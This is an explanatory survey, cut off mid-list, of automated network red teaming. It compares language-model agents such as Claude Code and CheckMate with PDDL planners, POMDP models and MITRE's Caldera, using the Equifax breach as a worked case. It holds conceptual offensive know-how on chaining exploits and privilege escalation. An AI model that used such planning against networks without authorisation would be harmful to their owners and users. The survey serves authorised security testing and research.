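# Automated red teaming with language-model agents, and the planning systems they are compared against

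## What an automated red team does and what parts it has

Automated red teaming uses software to carry out a simulated attack on a computer network, with the owner's permission and little or no human help, to test the network's defences. Much of the recent work uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can write prose, code and commands, to make the attacker's decisions. The model only produces text, so to act on a network it needs a scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory and a control loop. The model and scaffold together are called a language-model agent. The model chooses an action, and a tool carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. Older systems instead search a formal description of the network for a route to the goal, and some newer systems combine this kind of search with a language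 model.

People who work on AI safety also use "red teaming" to mean trying to make a language model misbehave, but in automated red teaming of networks, the model attacks the network.

### What a red team is for

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt by an adversary to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, carried out under real-world conditions to assess the security of both the organisation and its systems. Assessing the organisation includes assessing the people who watch the alerts.

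Two exercises that CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, described in August 2026 show why. CISA ran them at the same time, one at a water utility and one at a government organisation, with nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). The red team broke into both organisations and took full control of each one's domain, the system of accounts and permissions that governs its machines, as Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*. The water utility noticed quickly and cut off affected machines within minutes. The government organisation failed to act on its security alerts and learned of the breach only when CISA explained it afterwards, according to Starks (2026) in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*. A test that counted only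 break-ins would have given both the same score. CISA also uses such exercises to measure how long an intruder could stay on a network, and its team then works through the findings with the defenders.

A penetration test is an authorised search for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. It takes more than running a scanner. The NIST text reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing* calls for teams with demonstrable skill in networks, operating systems or applications. A penetration test is usually narrower than a red team exercise. According to *Intelligent, Automated Red Team Emulation* (Applebaum, Miller and colleagues, 2016), penetration testers typically concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities, whereas a red team assesses the whole state of a network by behaving as a real adversary would.

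Research on automation does not clearly separate penetration testing from red teaming. Systems that their designers call penetration testers often do much of what a red team does, and some test targets consist of a single vulnerable application. Such a target has no organisation whose response can be judged, so a good result on it is evidence only about the attacking part of a red team's job.

Adversary emulation is more specific still. The team imitates one particular group of attackers, using what analysts know about it, so that defenders can check whether they would detect or stop that group at each stage. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, contrast this with red teaming, in which the team thinks like an attacker without drawing on intelligence about a known one and tries to reach its objective undetected. Usage is not settled, since the 2016 paper, which Strom,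 Applebaum and Miller also co-wrote, describes red teams in general as emulating real adversaries, including their goals.

The reasons for automating red teaming are mostly practical. Applebaum and colleagues named cost, repeatability and expertise as the obstacles to regular red-team tests. To address them, they built a program that starts with the attacker already inside the perimeter, moves through the network and chooses its next steps with an automated planner. They reported that it was already being used to train defenders. Nine years later, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) gave much the same reasons in *Incalmo*. Organisations use red-team exercises to decide which vulnerabilities to patch first, evaluate their detection rules and rehearse their response. The results go out of date as the network changes, so the exercises need repeating, which is difficult when only a scarce and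 expensive team can run them.

### An intrusion that crosses several machines

*Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, outlines the broadly similar course that most intrusions follow. Attackers often begin by scanning the network to map it and find where interesting data might be. They choose a target and break in, generally while hiding where they come from. They then use the access rights they gain on the first machine to get into others. Along the way they try to make their traffic look like ordinary business, search for more stores of data, and copy out what they find.

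The report covers the 2017 breach at Equifax, one of the three largest US credit-reporting companies. On 10 March, two days after a government team publicised a flaw in a common piece of web software, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw on a server behind the portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They confirmed that they could run commands there but took nothing. From 13 May, attackers used the portal to query other databases and found unencrypted usernames and passwords in one data store. With these, they expanded their access from the portal's 3 databases to 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries. The attack lasted about 76 days before Equifax discovered it, and it exposed the personal information of at least 145.5 million people.

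The failures behind this were all ordinary. Equifax had circulated a warning about the flaw, but its mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for the portal never received it. A scan the following week also missed the flaw. The company's traffic-inspection device had been unable to inspect encrypted traffic since about ten months before the breach because a certificate had expired. Equifax had not isolated the portal's databases from its other databases, and it stored the credentials in plain text. These lapses led to a disaster because an attacker could exploit them in sequence.

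Singer and colleagues use the Equifax case to argue for testing whole networks. A red team might have shown the company that an attacker could use an unpatched server and a store of plain-text passwords to reach its most sensitive data, and that nobody was actively watching for data leaving the network. This is hindsight, and a red team could have missed the portal, as the company's own scan did. But a test of the portal alone would have found one flaw and shown little about what an attacker could reach through it.

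### A public catalogue of attacker behaviour

Comparing intrusions requires common names for what attackers do. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains a public catalogue of attacker behaviour called ATT&CK. It consists mainly of tactics, which are short-term goals such as obtaining credentials, and techniques, which are ways of reaching those goals. Sub-techniques are more specific versions of techniques, and procedures record how particular attackers have used either.

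The ATT&CK catalogue grew out of exercises on a closely monitored part of MITRE's own corporate network, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them, both working from the same list. Strom and colleagues date the first version to September 2013 and the first public one to May 2015, when it held 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By October 2026, the part covering company networks had grown to 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The same release added techniques involving AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

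Strom and colleagues warn against treating such a list as a checklist. Some entries describe things that administrators do every day, such as looking up a machine's network settings, and an alert for each occurrence would overwhelm analysts. A single test also cannot show whether a defender can catch a technique, since an attacker may have several ways of carrying it out. The catalogue gives the designer of an automated red team a useful vocabulary of possible actions, but it does not specify which of them makes sense next on a particular network. Automated systems differ most in how they make that choice.

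### Planner, executor and perceptor

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, who also built a system called CheckMate, divide an automated attacker into parts according to the job each one does:

- The planner works out which actions are feasible now and which of them is worth trying first.
- The executor turns that choice into a concrete action on the target and carries it out.
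- The perceptor converts whatever comes back, such as tool output or an error message, into facts that the planner can use.

Human teams work in a similar cycle. Singer and colleagues describe a red team that chooses a task, attempts it, updates its knowledge and its list of the machines it controls, and repeats this until it has met its goals or run out of time.

The Equifax breach illustrates one turn of the loop, though the attackers there were people. Suppose an automated red team controls the portal server and has the goal of reaching sensitive records. Its planner has a short list of facts: the system controls this server and can reach certain databases from it. Several actions are feasible, and the planner chooses to search the reachable data stores. The executor translates this into queries, runs them and returns the output, which may be long and messy. The perceptor extracts one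 important fact from the output, that the store contains credentials for other databases, and adds it to the list. On the next turn, the planner has the new option of using those credentials to access the other databases.

A mistake in one part can look like a mistake in another. If the perceptor overlooks the credentials, the planner will never propose using them, and an observer may conclude that the system plans badly. If the executor gets a query wrong and receives an empty answer, the planner may abandon a sound route. The final score doesn't show which part failed, so somebody has to read the record of the run, or replace one part and hold the others fixed.

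### Who or what fills each part

Wang and colleagues grouped ten systems by which component does each job. The five below cover most of the range. Classical planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal, where every action has stated preconditions and effects. A task tree is a hierarchical list of tasks and subtasks that records what the system has done and what remains. A finite-state machine is a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them.

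| System | Planner | Executor | Perceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChainReactor | Classical planning | Predefined actions, which a person carries out | Rules and a language model |
| PentestGPT | Language model with a task tree | Language model drafts the action, a person carries it out | Language model |
| AutoPT | Language model with a finite-state machine | Language-model agents | Language model |
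| CAI | Language model | Several agents with tools | No separate part |
| CheckMate | Extended form of classical planning | Language-model agent with predefined actions | Language model and rules |

Eight of the ten systems use a language model as the planner. Seven of those eight also give the model some structure, such as a tree, a graph or a running summary, which suggests that designers did not trust it to keep track of a long attack unaided. The eighth, CAI, has no such structure. It also has no separate perceptor, since a model that plans in ordinary language can read raw output directly. A person still acts as the executor in two of the ten systems, but none officially has a person as the planner.

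People have unofficially done much of the planning. Wang and colleagues complain that users of earlier systems often end up supervising and making decisions, and that studies become hard to compare because nobody can standardise how much help a user gives. In their own tests, they let a person choose default options, carry out the actions a system proposed and report the outcome, without adding any knowledge or guidance.

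Each way of building a part has drawbacks. A person can check the steps in a formal planner's reasoning, but someone must first describe the network and the available actions, which is difficult because real networks are large and keep changing. A language model needs no such description, but its plans tend to lose coherence over a long run, and its designers cannot easily see why it made a given choice. Executors perform poorly with weaknesses that show up only through a graphical interface, and with specialised tools that were rare in the model's training data. Perceptors have mostly handled text, although screenshots can also contain important information.

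In the same study, Claude Code performed best of the existing systems that Wang and colleagues tested, ahead of all the purpose-built ones. Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent, and it ran the company's Sonnet 4.5 model with no additions for the task. One could infer that the trees and graphs in elaborate planners had only compensated for weak models and would soon be a hindrance.

The study does not quite support that. When the researchers kept the model but changed the agent, or kept the agent but changed the model, neither combination confirmed an exploitable weakness on any target, so the scaffold evidently mattered too. Claude Code also dropped half-finished attempts and repeated work, faults that a separate planner should prevent. Singer and colleagues, working on larger networks, concluded that whether a model gives instructions as whole tasks or single commands matters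 more than its size. Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they do not settle which part of an automated red team limits its performance, or whether a separate planner or a human-written plan still helps as models improve.

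## Planners that search a formal model of the network

A classical planner works out the full sequence of steps to its goal before any of them runs on the network. Attack planners of this kind predate language-model agents by well over a decade, and researchers were still publishing new ones in October 2026.

### Facts, actions and a goal

Torralba, in *AI Planning*, defines a planning problem by a finite set of facts, a finite set of actions, a starting state and a goal. A state is simply the set of facts that are true at some moment. Each action *a* comes with three lists of facts: its preconditions pre(*a*), the facts add(*a*) that it makes true, and the facts del(*a*) that it makes false. A planner may apply *a* in a state *s* only if *s* contains every fact in pre(*a*). The new state is then

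*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

which means: take the old state, remove the deleted facts and put in the added ones. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state containing every fact in the goal.

Under this definition, the planner knows the starting state completely and every action has exactly one outcome. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2019) explains that one can therefore draw the states as points and the actions as arrows between them, and a plan is a path along the arrows.

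To avoid writing out every fact by hand, modellers use predicates, which are templates with blanks. For example, "the visitor is in room *x*" becomes a fact when *x* is replaced with a particular room. Actions also have blanks, called parameters. The standard language for writing these models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *ALFA-Chains* (Tulla, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) describes how PDDL divides a model into two files. The domain file holds the types of object, the predicates and the actions. The problem file lists the objects in one particular case, what is true of them at the start, and the goal. An analyst can keep the domain file and write a new problem file for each network, or give the same pair of files to a different planner.

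In PDDL, the action of walking through a locked door might look like this:

```
(:action go-through-locked-door
  :parameters (?a ?b - room ?k - key)
  :precondition (and (in ?a) (locked-door ?a ?b ?k) (holding ?k))
  :effect (and (in ?b) (not (in ?a))))
```

To go from room *a* to room *b*, the visitor must be in *a*, a locked door must join the two rooms, and the visitor must hold its key. Afterwards the visitor is in *b* and no longer in *a*.

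### A search through four rooms

In this example, the rooms of a building stand for machines, the doors for network connections, and a key for a password stored on one machine that gives access to another. The building has a hall, an office, a kitchen and an archive. Open doors join the hall to the office and the kitchen. A locked door joins the hall to the archive, and its key is in the office. A visitor starts in the hall and wants to reach the archive.

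Besides going through the locked door, the visitor can walk through an open door or pick up a key in the same room. A simple search checks every state reachable in one step, then in two, and so on, skipping any state it has already checked.

| Steps from the start | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | Hall, without the key |
| 1 | Office, without the key; kitchen, without the key |
| 2 | Office, with the key |
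| 3 | Hall, with the key |
| 4 | Kitchen, with the key; archive, with the key (goal) |

The planner returns four actions: go to the office, take the key, go back to the hall, and go through the locked door. It computes this order, which the description doesn't state, from the actions' preconditions. Going through the locked door requires the key, and taking the key requires being in the office.

Seven states are easy to list, but the number grows fast. With 20 rooms and 10 keys, each either picked up or not, there can be 20 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480 states. Practical planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and try the ones that seem closest first. Metric-FF, a planner that several attack-planning projects adopted, makes this estimate by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions add facts but never delete any. In that version, a visitor who moves to a new room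 still counts as being in the old one. The easier problem takes three steps from the office without the key and four from the kitchen, so the search tries the office first.

### From attack graphs to planners

Security researchers reached the same structure through their own work on attack graphs. An attack graph breaks possible attacks into small actions with preconditions and effects and shows how they combine. Speicher and colleagues trace the idea to Phillips and Swiler in 1998. Writers use the term loosely, some for a map of the individual threats and others for a graph of every state that any sequence of attacks could produce. The second kind is the drawing of points and arrows described earlier.

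A complete attack graph soon becomes unmanageable. Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013), in *Attack Planning in the Real World*, cite a 2005 review which found that most attack-graph methods had worked only on networks of fewer than 20 machines. A planner avoids much of this work because it can find one attack path without building the whole graph.

Another way to limit the computation is to assume that attackers never lose anything they have gained. Metric-FF makes the same assumption in its estimates, but here it applies to the problem itself. It suits attackers better than visitors, because an intruder who moves on to a second machine usually keeps control of the first. But it rules out some real events. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues point out that a failed attempt may crash the target and close off a route that was open before. Their planner uses the assumption only to guide its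 search, so its model can still include such losses.

### Planning an attack on a whole network

*Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning* (Boddy, Gohde and colleagues, 2005) describes a planner built for analysts worried about malicious insiders. Its model covered a document system with four machines, a firewall and a few staff. The model had 124 predicates and 56 actions, and it included rooms, doors, locks and keys because an insider can walk into a colleague's office as well as misuse a computer.

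The researchers gave an imaginary employee the goal of reading a secret document and ran Metric-FF to find a plan. Each time it returned one, they changed a line or two of the model to block that plan and ran it again. After they had blocked seven attacks, no plan remained. They then let the system administrator join the conspiracy, and the planner found two more. The nine plans had 18 to 44 steps. The planner found six of them in less than a second each, and the slowest took under five seconds.

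Some of this speed came from a lot of work on the model. Metric-FF fills in the parameters of every action before it starts searching, so an action with nine parameters and three candidates for each has 3⁹ = 19,683 versions. Boddy and colleagues split such actions into smaller ones, a process they call "more a matter of art than algorithm". Even so, a test with 231 objects produced nearly 200,000 filled-in actions and took over two and a half minutes, because the computer ran out of memory. The experts who reviewed the work thought a realistic model would need to be about ten times larger.

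Boddy and colleagues also rejected hierarchical planning, in which a person specifies how to break large tasks into smaller ones. They wanted combinations that nobody had foreseen, and predefined breakdowns were little help in finding them.

Lucangeli Obes and colleagues, from the security company Core Security, connected a planner to a working penetration-testing tool. Their software translated the tool's library of exploits, programs that take advantage of particular vulnerabilities, into a PDDL domain, and what the tool knew about the network into a PDDL problem. The planner then produced a plan, which the tool carried out against the target. Each action included the exploit's average running time in earlier tests, so the planner could look for a quick attack. Core Security (2010) had presented the design and the ranges it was testing before the paper appeared.

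The planners were Metric-FF and SGPlan, which splits a problem into parts and solves each with a modified Metric-FF. The domain had up to 1,800 actions, because an exploit needed a separate action for each operating system it worked on. SGPlan planned an attack on a network of 480 machines in 25 seconds. In another test, the attack had to pass through 20 machines in turn. The plan had more than 60 steps, but finding it took no more memory than finding a short one.

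These two results come from different experiments. The 480-machine test required only one move from a captured machine to another, and the test with 20 such moves used a network of 120 machines. The large networks were simulations with four basic types of machine. Still, the experiments make a good case that search was no longer the main obstacle for a medium-sized network if the planner already had a description of it. Speicher and colleagues note that Core Security had used planning commercially since at least 2010. Use on live networks spread more slowly. *HARMer* (2020) reported that only a few attack-planning methods had driven an automated red team, while researchers had tried the others in isolation.

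Later planners are quick too. Tulla and colleagues' ALFA-Chains found a route through a simulated network of 200 machines in 3.16 seconds. On a smaller, realistic network with a firewall, it found 12 routes beyond the one the researchers knew of, and they confirmed one of the 12 by carrying it out by hand. To build the planner's actions, they used the language model GPT-4o to help label the access each exploit requires and gives. A person still wrote the problem file, including the network's layout and the software on each machine.

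### Chains inside a single machine

Describing one machine is much easier than describing a network, because a program already running on the machine can collect most of the facts. *ChainReactor* (De Pasquale, Grishchenko and colleagues, 2024) uses this to look for privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account gains administrator powers. The tool records a Unix machine's programs, settings and known vulnerabilities and writes the PDDL problem automatically. A planner called Powerlifted then searches for a chain of actions that ends in administrator access. Powerlifted does not list every combination of action and objects in advance, which matters on a machine with thousands of files. The chains can combine real vulnerabilities with actions that are harmless on their own.

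De Pasquale and colleagues tested ChainReactor on three deliberately vulnerable practice machines and on rented cloud machines. It rediscovered known chains on the practice machines. On the cloud machines, it found previously unreported chains on 16 of 504 at Amazon and 4 of 177 at Digital Ocean, about 3% of the total. The low rate is hard to interpret because it is not known how many of the other machines had chains that the model could not represent.

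ChainReactor returns one plan at a time. To get a different one, the user can delete a fact that the first plan relied on and run the planner again. Boddy and colleagues also had difficulty getting different plans in 2005. They warned that a planner required only to produce more plans may add irrelevant steps to the one it has, while a defender wants routes that differ in some interesting way.

Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2026) address this in *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* with APEX, a system that combines planning with Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible action sequences. In each round it picks a promising branch, extends it by an action, tries a random continuation and uses the result to update its estimate of the branch's value. It can continue after its first success, so it can return several attack chains. Its weakness is that most random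 sequences of actions on a computer achieve nothing.

APEX narrows the choice of actions in two ways. First, it divides the attack into phases. In the opening phase, it works out what the attacker can already do. The search then cycles through actions that change permissions, actions that use the latest change, and actions that bring the goal closer. Second, within each phase, a modified version of Powerlifted lists only the actions whose preconditions currently hold. The phases cut the average number of actions to consider from 952 to 219.

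Ying and colleagues compared APEX with Powerlifted alone and with Monte Carlo tree search alone on 30 artificial problems of increasing size that they generated. Each problem had 500 to 3,000 objects and at least one solution, and each method had half an hour per problem.

| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 | Average planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Powerlifted | 17 | 649.5 s |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2 | 1,632.7 s |
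| APEX | 28 | 799.8 s |

The paper labels Powerlifted an optimal planner, but the researchers set it to accept any plan, so APEX's win was not due to Powerlifted having to find the shortest one. The claim that APEX also plans faster has weaker support. APEX's average time is longer than Powerlifted's, and the two averages may not cover the same problems. Powerlifted failed on 13 of the 30 problems. If each failed run had lasted the full half hour, those runs alone would have brought its average over all 30 to 780 seconds. The reported average is lower, so either those runs stopped early or the average leaves some of them out. If it covers only solved problems, the comparison is unfair to APEX, whose average includes harder ones.

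APEX found 12 chains on five practice machines, with at least one on each, and the researchers checked all 12 by hand. It also found chains on 27 of 291 cloud machines, including nine chains that nobody had reported before.

Ying and colleagues rebuilt ChainReactor's planning process and ran both systems on 50 of the cloud machines. APEX found chains on six and ChainReactor on two, both of which APEX had also found. This favours APEX, but the difference is only four machines. The total number of chains, 14 against 2, is weaker evidence because ChainReactor stops after its first plan. APEX searched each machine for an average of 14.4 minutes and ChainReactor for 25.1, which is better evidence of speed than the artificial problems provide.

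### What a complete search guarantees

A planner can prove that no attack exists, which a language model cannot do. Boddy and colleagues explain how the planner Metric-FF does this. It first runs a fast search that can miss a plan. If that fails, it runs a slower search that is complete, meaning that it will find a plan if there is one, so if this search ends without a plan, none exists.

The proof applies only to the model, though. If the description of the four rooms doesn't include the key, the search visits the hall, the office and the kitchen, runs out of new states and correctly reports that the archive is unreachable. The search reports the same result if there is a spare key under a mat in the kitchen that nobody wrote down, even though the visitor could use it to get in.

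False facts in the model produce plans that fail. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues warn that even well-tested exploits do not always work, and a plan reaches its goal only if every action succeeds. The tester can at least see from a failed plan that something is wrong with the model, but gets no such sign when a fact is missing, and somebody may take the lack of a plan as evidence that the network is safe.

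The guarantee also requires that the planner have enough time and memory to finish. Powerlifted alone solved none of Ying and colleagues' problems at the two largest sizes, although every one had a solution. APEX gives up completeness to solve more of them. It considers only chains that fit its phases, and it stops at a depth of 20 actions. When it finds nothing, there may still be a longer chain, or one with steps in an order the designers did not allow for.

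More computing power would help with these limits, but it would not supply missing facts about the network. The model has to include what each machine runs, which machines can reach which others, and what access every account has. Speicher and colleagues say that such complete knowledge is often unavailable to both the modeler and the attacker. They could derive most of a model from a vulnerability scan and public databases, adding only the network's layout by hand. But scans are sometimes wrong, and a planner working from the scan that missed Equifax's flaw would have found no way in through the portal.

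Boddy and colleagues found that very detailed models take a lot of labour and go out of date quickly, because even minor network changes require extensive rework. A coarse model lasts longer but gives plans too vague to be useful, such as taking over the server and then reading the document. Adding a new action can also require changes to existing ones. For example, to represent an attacker who recovers secrets from temporary storage on a disk, the modeller must revise every action that might leave a secret there. Ying and colleagues still had to work out by hand what each known vulnerability lets an attacker do, and their model leaves out attacks on hardware and the operating system kernel. Language models may take over some of this work, and *CVE2AP* (2026) uses them to generate attack paths in PDDL.

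The owner of a network can build a formal model of it more easily than an intruder can, because the owner can supply the configuration. The owner can then test a proposed repair on the model before touching a real machine, and learn what a well-informed attacker could do. Imitating an outsider is harder, because an outsider spends much of an intrusion gathering information. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues assumed that this information gathering was finished before planning began, and left incomplete knowledge for future work. Classical planning requires each action to have a known result, so it has no natural way to represent scanning a machine to find out what it runs. For this reason, Sarraute (2012), in *Automatización de Planning de Ataques Informáticos*, used partially observable models, which let a plan mix scanning with attacking. CheckMate, built by Wang and colleagues, keeps a form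 of classical planning but uses a language model to help update its facts during the attack.

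## Planners for a network that is only partly known

Even a company that tests its own network doesn't know everything about it. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, point out that a testing tool can keep track of which machines exist and how they connect, since this seldom changes, but not of the software on every machine when individual users control it. Scanning everything before planning takes time and adds network traffic, and still leaves some doubt. They wanted a planner that could decide when a scan was worth the time and traffic.

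A planner with incomplete information about the network can assign a probability to everything unknown. Alternatively, it can plan with the information it has, carry out one action, and plan again with whatever that action reveals.

### Choosing an action when the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model of choice when the true state is hidden and outcomes are uncertain. It consists of:

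- a set *S* of possible states and a set *A* of actions
- a transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′
- a set of possible observations, and a function *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*), the probability of observing *o* when action *a* has led to *s*′
- a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), which is negative when an action costs more than it gains
- an initial belief *b*₀, which gives every state a probability.

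The planner never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief state *b*, a probability for each possible state, and revises it after every action. If it takes action *a* and observes *o*, the new probability of state *s*′ is

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum is the probability of having arrived in *s*′, before taking the observation *o* into account. The formula multiplies this sum by the probability of observing *o* in *s*′, then divides by Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*), the overall probability of *o*, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

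Suppose the visitor to the four rooms is no longer sure where the key is, and gives a probability of 0.3 to its being in the office. A metal detector at the office door beeps 90% of the time if the key is inside and 20% of the time if it is not. Using the detector does not move the key, so the sum is simply the old belief. If the detector beeps, the new belief is

*b*′(key in office) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

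The probability has more than doubled, but there is still about a one-in-three chance that the key is somewhere else. If the detector stays silent, the probability falls to 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05.

The solution to a POMDP is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every belief. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor *γ* slightly below 1. The value of a belief under that policy is

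*V*(*b*) = maxₐ [ *r*(*b*, *a*) + *γ* Σₒ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*) *V*(*b*′) ]

where *r*(*b*, *a*) is the average immediate reward and *b*′ is the belief after observing *o*. In words, the value of an action is what it earns now plus the average value of the beliefs it may lead to.

This lets a planner put a value on information. Suppose finding the key earns a reward of 30 and searching the office carries a penalty of 10. At a belief of 0.3, a search is worth 0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1, so the visitor should not search. Now suppose the visitor can use the detector first, at a penalty of 2. If it beeps, which happens with probability 0.41, a search is worth about 9.8. If it stays silent, the visitor gives up and loses only the 2. Ignoring the discount, using the detector first is worth 0.41 × 9.8 − 2, or about 2, even though the detector changes nothing in the building.

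### Scans and exploits in one plan

*Automated planning for remote penetration testing* (2009) used POMDP techniques to plan tests of a machine or network without prior knowledge of it. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann defined the states and actions in detail in a model they first presented at a workshop in 2011. Each state records the software on each machine and whether the attacker controls it. The attacker can run a test, which reveals something about a machine, run an exploit, which may give control of it, or give up.

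In their model, repeating a test or exploit on the same configuration always gives the same result, so there is no point in repeating one, unlike with the metal detector. The attacker is therefore uncertain only about which configuration the machine has, and updates its belief by ruling configurations out. In one example, a machine could have any of eight equally likely configurations. A test that distinguishes two families of operating system rules out four of them, and the probability of each remaining configuration rises from 1/8 to 1/4. If the attacker instead tries an exploit that works on only one of the eight, and it fails, the probability of each of the other seven rises to 1/7.

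A failed exploit can also change the estimated chance that a different one will work. *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2012) gives an example with two exploits that the same protective feature blocks. Gaining control earns a reward of 100, and each attempt subtracts 10. At first, the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10. If the first exploit fails, the protection is probably switched on. The second exploit's chance then falls to about 5%, which makes its expected value negative, so the policy drops it.

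The policies also skip tests that are not worth running. In another example, with four exploits, Sarraute and colleagues found that the best policy made one check relevant to the two most promising exploits and, if the result was favourable, immediately tried the one more likely to work. The usual fixed procedure would identify the operating system first, but the policy skipped that step because a good guess was already available.

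### The number of states

A network of only ten machines, with five uncertain yes-or-no facts about each, has 2⁵⁰ possible states, or about 10¹⁵. A belief assigns a probability to each state, and storing one as a plain list, at eight bytes per probability, would take about nine million gigabytes. A classical planner has the same number of possible states, but it is given the starting state and can ignore most of the others. A POMDP planner has to consider every state that might be the true one, and compare policies over infinitely many possible beliefs.

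Sarraute and colleagues used SARSOP, a solver that avoids some of this work by calculating values only for selected beliefs and estimating the rest. Solving time still grew exponentially with the number of machines. At eight machines with only one exploit each, the problem had 6,562 states, and the solver ran out of memory while reading the problem file. With only the tester's computer and one target, however, it could handle 50 exploits if the last test was no more than about 20 days earlier.

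A 2012 program called 4AL uses POMDPs only for single machines. It splits the network into groups of subnetworks, compares paths through each group, and chooses which machine to attack first in each subnetwork. For each machine, it solves a small POMDP, then adds the value of whatever that machine would give access to. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, 4AL finished in under 37 seconds.

To measure the loss from this shortcut, Sarraute and colleagues compared 4AL's policies with those from a single POMDP of the whole network. On average, 4AL's were 1.96% worse, and the largest loss was 14.1%. But they could compare the two only on networks of up to six machines, because the full problem was not solvable beyond that. The average loss rose from roughly zero at one machine to 4.37% at six, so the small overall average is weak evidence about a network of 100. They also left open whether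 their method was more cost-effective than scanning everything and running a classical planner, as Core Security's product did.

Researchers still often state the problem as a POMDP, even when they do not solve it as one. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) identifies scaling as the one critical issue with the POMDP approach. *NASimJax* (2026) defines its task as a POMDP and trains policies on it by trial and error.

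### Where the probabilities come from

The planner needs an initial belief about the network, which a faster computer would not provide. Sarraute and colleagues started from the configuration found by the previous test and modelled what might have changed since. In their model, each program may stay as it is on a given day, move to the next version, or jump to the latest one. If *U* is the table of daily probabilities and *v*₀ is the belief at the last test, the belief after *t* days is *Uᵗv*₀. For example, a program with a 2% daily chance of an update has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of being unchanged after 30 days.

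The problems took longer to solve as the days passed. They then became quicker to solve again, because after a long enough gap most programs had probably reached their latest version. The model is simple, and the researchers estimated its probabilities by hand. It treated each program's updates as independent, although the 2012 version allowed for programs that need particular versions of others.

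Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2018), in *Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning*, regard the need for an accurate initial belief as the most important weakness of the POMDP approach. They argue that it is unclear how to get reliable probabilities, that different choices may significantly change the result, and that this makes the analysis less useful to an administrator. People also find it hard to set the rewards, which requires deciding how much each machine is worth relative to the others and to the risk of detection.

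This criticism comes partly from the people who proposed the model. Hoffmann also co-wrote the 2018 paper, and had already described the question of how to obtain the initial belief as "still wide open" in *Simulated Penetration Testing* (2015). Speicher and colleagues, including Hoffmann, wrote in 2019 that POMDPs do not scale in either modelling or computation.

Dropping the hidden state reduces how many numbers the model needs. Hoffmann describes an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) in which each exploit has a fixed chance of success. These probabilities were easier to obtain because Core Security already had statistics on how often each exploit worked. But a failure no longer changes the planner's estimates. If an exploit has a 30% chance of success, the model gives ten attempts on the same machine a 97% chance of at least one success, although in reality the tenth attempt would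 usually fail for the same reason as the first. Hoffmann therefore allows each exploit only once per machine. This prevents repeated attempts, but a failure still doesn't affect the estimated chances of related exploits.

Shmaryahu and colleagues used contingent planning, which keeps the hidden state but lists the possible configurations without assigning them probabilities. The plan is a tree that branches on what the attacker observes. For example, the attacker might take one action if a machine runs a particular system and another if it doesn't. A branch may end without success only when no route to the target remains.

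They tested it on small networks sampled from scans of real ones, with a POMDP solver for comparison. These are the results with three machines:

| States in the POMDP | POMDP time | Contingent planning time | POMDP reward | Contingent planning reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.25 s | 0.12 s | 393 | 316 |
| 4,913 | 587 s | 0.18 s | 270 | 245 |
| 8,323 | 3,349 s | 0.19 s | 139 | 115 |
| 20,213 | No result | 0.3 s | No result | 104 |

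Where both methods finished, including on two networks of two machines, contingent planning earned 80% to 93% of the POMDP's expected reward, a modest loss for such a gain in speed. The exact percentages mean little because they depend on values that the researchers chose themselves and consider the weakest part of their model.

The contingent planner also produced plans for two real organisations' networks, with 35 and 95 machines. Planning for the smaller network took 116 seconds. For the larger, the paper gives 3,270 as both the number of seconds and the number of nodes in the plan, so one of these may be a misprint. The researchers added the uncertainty to both models artificially, since their scans had already identified the software on each machine.

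### Caldera's first planners

MITRE took a different approach in the work that led to Caldera, its open-source system for adversary emulation. The planner that Applebaum and colleagues presented in 2016 combined classical planning, Markov decision processes and Monte Carlo simulation, which means running many random trials. Miller, Alford and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Adversary Emulation*, explain how it worked. The model had separate facts for what was true of the network and what the attacker knew. For example, two machines might be connected without the attacker being aware of it. To choose an action, the planner went through four steps:

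1. It invented a complete network that agreed with everything it knew so far.
2. For each type of action, it found the plans that reached that action soonest on the invented network.
3. It scored these plans and recorded the first action of the best one as a vote.
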